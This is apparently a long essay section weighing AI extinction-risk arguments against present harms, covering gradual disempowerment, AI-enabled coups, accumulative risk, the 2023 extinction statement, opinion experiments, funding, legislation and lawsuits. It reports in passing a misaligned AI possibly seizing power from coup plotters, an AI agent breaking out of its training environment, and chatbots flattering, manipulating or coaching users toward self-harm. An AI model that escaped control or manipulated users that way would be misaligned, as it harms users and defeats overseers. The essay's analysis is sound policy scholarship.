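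The argument is strongest as a reply to the view that aligning each AI system with its owner would be enough, because every system in the story could do exactly what its owner asks. It is weaker as a forecast. It needs AI to replace people in almost all work, since a country that still needs half its workers has to keep them reasonably content. It also assumes that political rights depend heavily on economic usefulness. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they keep their votes and incomes after they stop working, but they live in countries that still need their children's labour. Nobody has seen a state that needs none of its citizens, so there is no direct evidence either way.

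If the argument is right, safety policy would include measures that look much like ordinary social policy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from widespread AI use to people who have no paid work and cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, from managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs. Most critics of the community think the harm to the worker is reason enough for such measures, but in this literature a lost job matters chiefly because of what might follow when nearly everyone has lost theirs.

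Weapons and surveillance can reduce a ruler's dependence on people more directly. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a 2025 Forethought report, notes that even dictators rely on others, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could let a small group, or one person, do without them. The most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and established democracies would also be at risk. Dafoe anticipated part of this argument in 2018, when he wrote about soldiers' consent. The coups report extends it to the whole government and adds AI companies to the possible plotters.

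A coup of this kind could end in loss of control even though it is meant to put a person in charge, according to one reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups*. Plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and would have few people available to keep those systems in check, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. If so, laws that stop leaders from using AI against their own institutions would also give some protection against a machine takeover.

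These newer ideas have not produced an agreed order. Dafoe (2022) kept four clusters of risk but broadened the one about totalitarianism to "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists failure to control AI, misuse by rogue actors, great-power war and authoritarian lock-in. This list closely resembles the one from 2018, except that misuse has replaced the erosion of values. Job loss is again missing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, groups autonomous weapons with biological and cyber attacks under misuse, and mass unemployment with the concentration of power under risks that build up slowly.

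### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a broader case for taking present harms seriously on the community's own terms. Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" for the usual picture, in which a very powerful system causes one abrupt disaster. In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller harms, including manipulation, misinformation, discrimination, surveillance and job loss, weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once said that Timnit Gebru's worries, unlike his own, were not "existentially serious". On Kasirzadeh's view, the two kinds of worry could be about different stages of the same process.

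She quotes Ord's definition of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". This makes him seem more convinced that disaster would be sudden than he is, since he also lists a slow slide into an AI-controlled future. His definition may require only a point of no return, which a gradual process can have. Still, most of his chapter concerns a takeover, as does much of the earlier literature.

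Financial crises show how AI risks could accumulate. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that a crisis can happen without any single powerful bank causing it. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, no failure prompted stricter rules before the whole system had become fragile enough for one shock to bring it down. Societies that wait for a serious AI accident before acting might therefore wait too long.

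Being cautious about one decision at a time fails for a similar reason. Suppose that each of a hundred decisions to deploy AI adds one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. No single decision looks reckless, but together they carry a risk of nearly 10%. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose to look at the whole series, given how they have handled climate change. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers replying to her, share that doubt. But they think a rational regulator could solve the problem by accounting for how each year's deployment makes AI harder to remove later, and by stopping once the total risk passes a limit.

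The same dynamics might cause serious harm well short of a collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that focusing on vivid catastrophes can lead people to overlook damage from everyday chatbot use. Over months of conversation with a chatbot that remembers its user, flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy could each make the others worse. The paper argues partly by analogy with social media, so it gives a good reason to study users over long periods but does not show how large the effect is.

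Cappelen and colleagues, who defend the older picture, answer part of this. They say that the speed of a catastrophe and its result are separate matters, because AI systems could gather power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once. They also doubt that AI would leave people alive in lasting misery, since they see no clear reason why competition for resources would stop after pushing humanity down to bare subsistence. This is a reasonable reply to fears of permanent poverty, but it does not address the mild version of gradual disempowerment, in which people live comfortably and no longer matter.

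In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights converge until society collapses. The best reply comes from Jedlička (2026), *Why do we need social singularity?*, which accepts that slow risks deserve attention but objects that every feedback loop in such stories makes things worse. People in real societies also push back. They interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, and they have changed the course of earlier technologies. A slide into disaster without serious opposition is therefore less likely than it looks.

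The objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh's scenario than against gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not organise to stop the process. They answer that the companies replacing workers would also have the money to influence governments and public opinion. It is unclear whether that influence would be enough to defeat a large and angry majority. Jedlička does not think resistance makes the future safe. He expects that fear of very powerful AI could set off severe social conflict before such AI exists.

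Above all, the accumulative argument lacks a way to tell which harms are dangerous in this sense. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work, and until that is done a government cannot know whether to worry more about surveillance, unemployment or misinformation. Vredenburgh suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks have run since the financial crisis to see whether a bank would survive a sudden shock. A comparable test for AI might measure how well a country's courts, elections or power grid would cope if the AI systems they relied on failed together, though she notes that researchers have not yet developed such methods.

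## Does putting extinction on the agenda push present harms off it?

Critics of the existential-risk community say talk of extinction takes attention, money and legislation away from the harms AI already does. The largest experiments on public opinion have found no consistent sign of this, and some well-known groups that work on present harms received larger grants after extinction became front-page news. Governments have a more mixed record.

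### One sentence and its signatories

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatories ask for "a" global priority, not the first one, and they give no probability and recommend no policy. They compare the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but not with other dangers from AI such as surveillance, autonomous weapons or job loss. The statement therefore does not rank AI's dangers, although a reader could easily infer a ranking because it mentions only extinction. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further by putting the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear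 War", while the statement compares only how much priority the risks deserve.

The sentence was short enough to attract people who agreed on little else. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the American congressman Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several professors at Chinese universities. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later argued that discrimination and surveillance could add up to a catastrophe, also signed, so signing did not commit anyone to the idea of a sudden machine takeover. Meta's leaders had not signed when the press release went out.

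The release also calls it crucial to address harms people around the world already feel. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and said that industry and governments "need to also seriously confront" the threat to human existence. He did not list discrimination or privacy, which are among the critics' main examples.

Hendrycks and two colleagues gave a fuller list later in 2023, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They sorted the dangers into malicious use, races between companies or armed forces, accidents caused by badly run organisations, and rogue AI systems that escape control. The paper includes surveillance, autonomous weapons and mass unemployment, mostly as steps towards worse outcomes.

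### The distraction charge

A parliament can pass only so many laws in a session, and a regulator has a limited staff. If officials spend their time on systems that do not exist yet, they have less time for the software that already screens job applicants or helps the police choose whom to watch. Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner, then of Human Rights Watch, made this argument in 2023, as did a *Nature* editorial soon after the statement appeared. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven called vague talk of extinction "a smokescreen" for duller and more urgent problems. The article gives discrimination, privacy and labour rights as examples.

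The critics add that the distraction suits the companies. An executive who warns about a future superintelligence looks responsible and gets invited to advise on the rules, which may exempt the products on sale today. Some direct evidence supports this. In 2023 Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI called for strong oversight of superintelligence but wrote that "we should be careful not to water down the focus" by applying similar standards to much weaker technology, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. A rule that covered only future systems would have put little burden on OpenAI at the time.

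Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a scholarly version of the charge in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered who owns the infrastructure, how much power the largest technology companies have or how societies would respond. They want researchers to study the conditions that any AI catastrophe would need, such as dependence on privately owned systems, because those conditions already exist and regulators can act on them. This advice is useful even to someone who thinks extinction is likely.

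Their political evidence is weaker. They present Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, and Vice-President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, as signs that existential risk has become central to American policy. But Trump, according to Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, which is not what the community asked for.

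Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply to the charge by asking, for each supposed effect, whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it harms work on present problems. Investment in generative AI did rise about eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings do. Technology executives do dominate policy discussions, but executives in other industries also did so, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. Frightening the public would also be a risky strategy for a company that wanted to avoid regulation. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

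The self-interest argument also applies to companies that play down future risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about its future were speculative. Meta could benefit from that view because it would weaken the case for restricting powerful new models. A company's motives are therefore weak evidence of whether its warning or reassurance is correct.

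Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported, but they concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias might spend a safety budget on cleaning training data, which someone worried about takeover might consider ineffective. The charge can be tested separately for public opinion, funding and government policy.

### What the public worries about

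The most careful test of public opinion is Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years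 and how great its impact would be, though not every experiment used all three measures.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

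In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third, larger experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact slightly higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. So the lower rating in the second experiment may well have been a fluke, but the experiments do not rule out a small distraction effect.

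They also measured something narrower than what most critics have in mind. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas newspaper readers may see such headlines for years. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, without having to choose among them as a legislature does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

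Americans cared about present harms well before the statement. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans for what became GovAI and found that they considered all 13 AI problems on a list important for companies and governments to manage. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared those answers with the views of machine-learning researchers. Both groups put data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving vehicles among their top five. By May 2023, according to a poll cited in the press release, 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The surveys asked different questions, so they do not show a trend. But together with the 2024 experiments, they suggest that people can start to worry about extinction and still worry about privacy and jobs.

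The community may even need present harms to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in the scenario. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with things closer to daily life, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want limits on powerful AI have a practical reason to talk about the harms their critics care about.

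### Money and attention

Critics of the community kept their audience when extinction became a popular subject in spring 2023. People searched Google for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" more often after that spring than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the first wave of alarm. Prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, gained Twitter followers faster than before. The public quarrel probably drew attention to both sides.

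Some of the grants grew too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $0.57 million over five years, so the yearly amount rose almost fourfold. Ford also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without setting a timetable.

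These figures rule out little beyond a sudden collapse in support. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the statement. Interest in all kinds of AI was growing fast, and nobody knows how much money the critics would have received if extinction had never become a topic. The figures are also from 2023, which is too early to show a slow decline. On the other hand, the effective-altruist donors who pay for much of the work on existential risk might not have funded research on discrimination instead.

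The figures also leave out people's careers and reputations. The organisation AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers about extinction, and half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or more. But Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey had not drawn on the main AI ethics conferences. If policymakers treat such surveys as representative of the field, they will hear less from specialists in present harms, however well funded those specialists are. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that the different concerns add up to a single reason for care.

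### What governments did

The statement reached politicians quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Britain held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and job loss. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but it made present harms a lower priority at the most prominent AI meeting of the year.

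By contrast, President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the safety of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical dangers would divert lawmakers' attention, but she praised the order as comprehensive.

California is an even clearer test, because its legislature passed bills of both kinds in 2024. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the largest models and made their developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, but he signed several bills against deepfakes. The laws on present harms therefore passed even though SB 1047 had taken up a great deal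 of attention. A year later Newsom signed both SB 53, a milder catastrophic-risk law that makes leading developers publish their safety plans, and a law requiring companion chatbots to have safeguards for users who talk about suicide.

At the federal level, both causes lost ground together. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing both its protections against discrimination and its reporting rules for powerful models. International summits also moved away from the subject of Bletchley. The next large ones, in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, replaced "safety" in their names with "action" and "impact". In these cases, both kinds of regulation competed mainly with the desire for growth and for an advantage over China.

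The critics' best example is Britain, where a public body narrowed its agenda as they had predicted. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. But the new priorities were mainly crime and national security, and Britain was trying to stay close to the US government at the time, so talk of extinction was probably only part of the cause.

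Since then, American states have begun to combine the two agendas. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of harming children by giving advice on self-harm and addicting young users. In September the state asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states sued in October, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to hurt themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that it is aligned with human values. The states are using injuries that have already happened as grounds for controlling systems that do not exist yet. The courts have not decided whether the law allows this.

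### The companies' own warnings

In November 2026, Altman went further than the 2023 statement. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a condition for continuing to build smarter AI, which Altman and Brockman still consider imperative.

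Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where that limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not. Without those details the proposal is a statement of intent. It also covers only capability, so a laboratory could meet every limit while selling a system that discriminated against job applicants.

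The companies have accepted some delays, which counts against the view that their warnings are only publicity. Constantin reports that in September an AI agent broke out of the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, and that the company says it then paused work on its strongest models. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on the day of Altman's proposal, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But the companies chose these delays and can end them, and a limit shared with rivals would hurt a company less than stopping alone.

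Opponents are also using the warnings against the companies. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop them from developing or releasing new models. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's remark that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, in breach of California's law on unfair competition. The case may fail, but such warnings are a poor way for a company to avoid regulation because they expose it to a ban on its main product.

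The plaintiffs are mostly groups that work on consumer protection and children's safety online, so concern about catastrophe has spread to organisations that began with present harms. Swenson reports that they told the court the threat from advanced AI had forced them to divert resources from other planned work. They may have made this claim partly to establish their right to sue. If it is accurate, this is a small example of the displacement that critics feared, although the organisations themselves decided that the newer danger justified diverting the resources.
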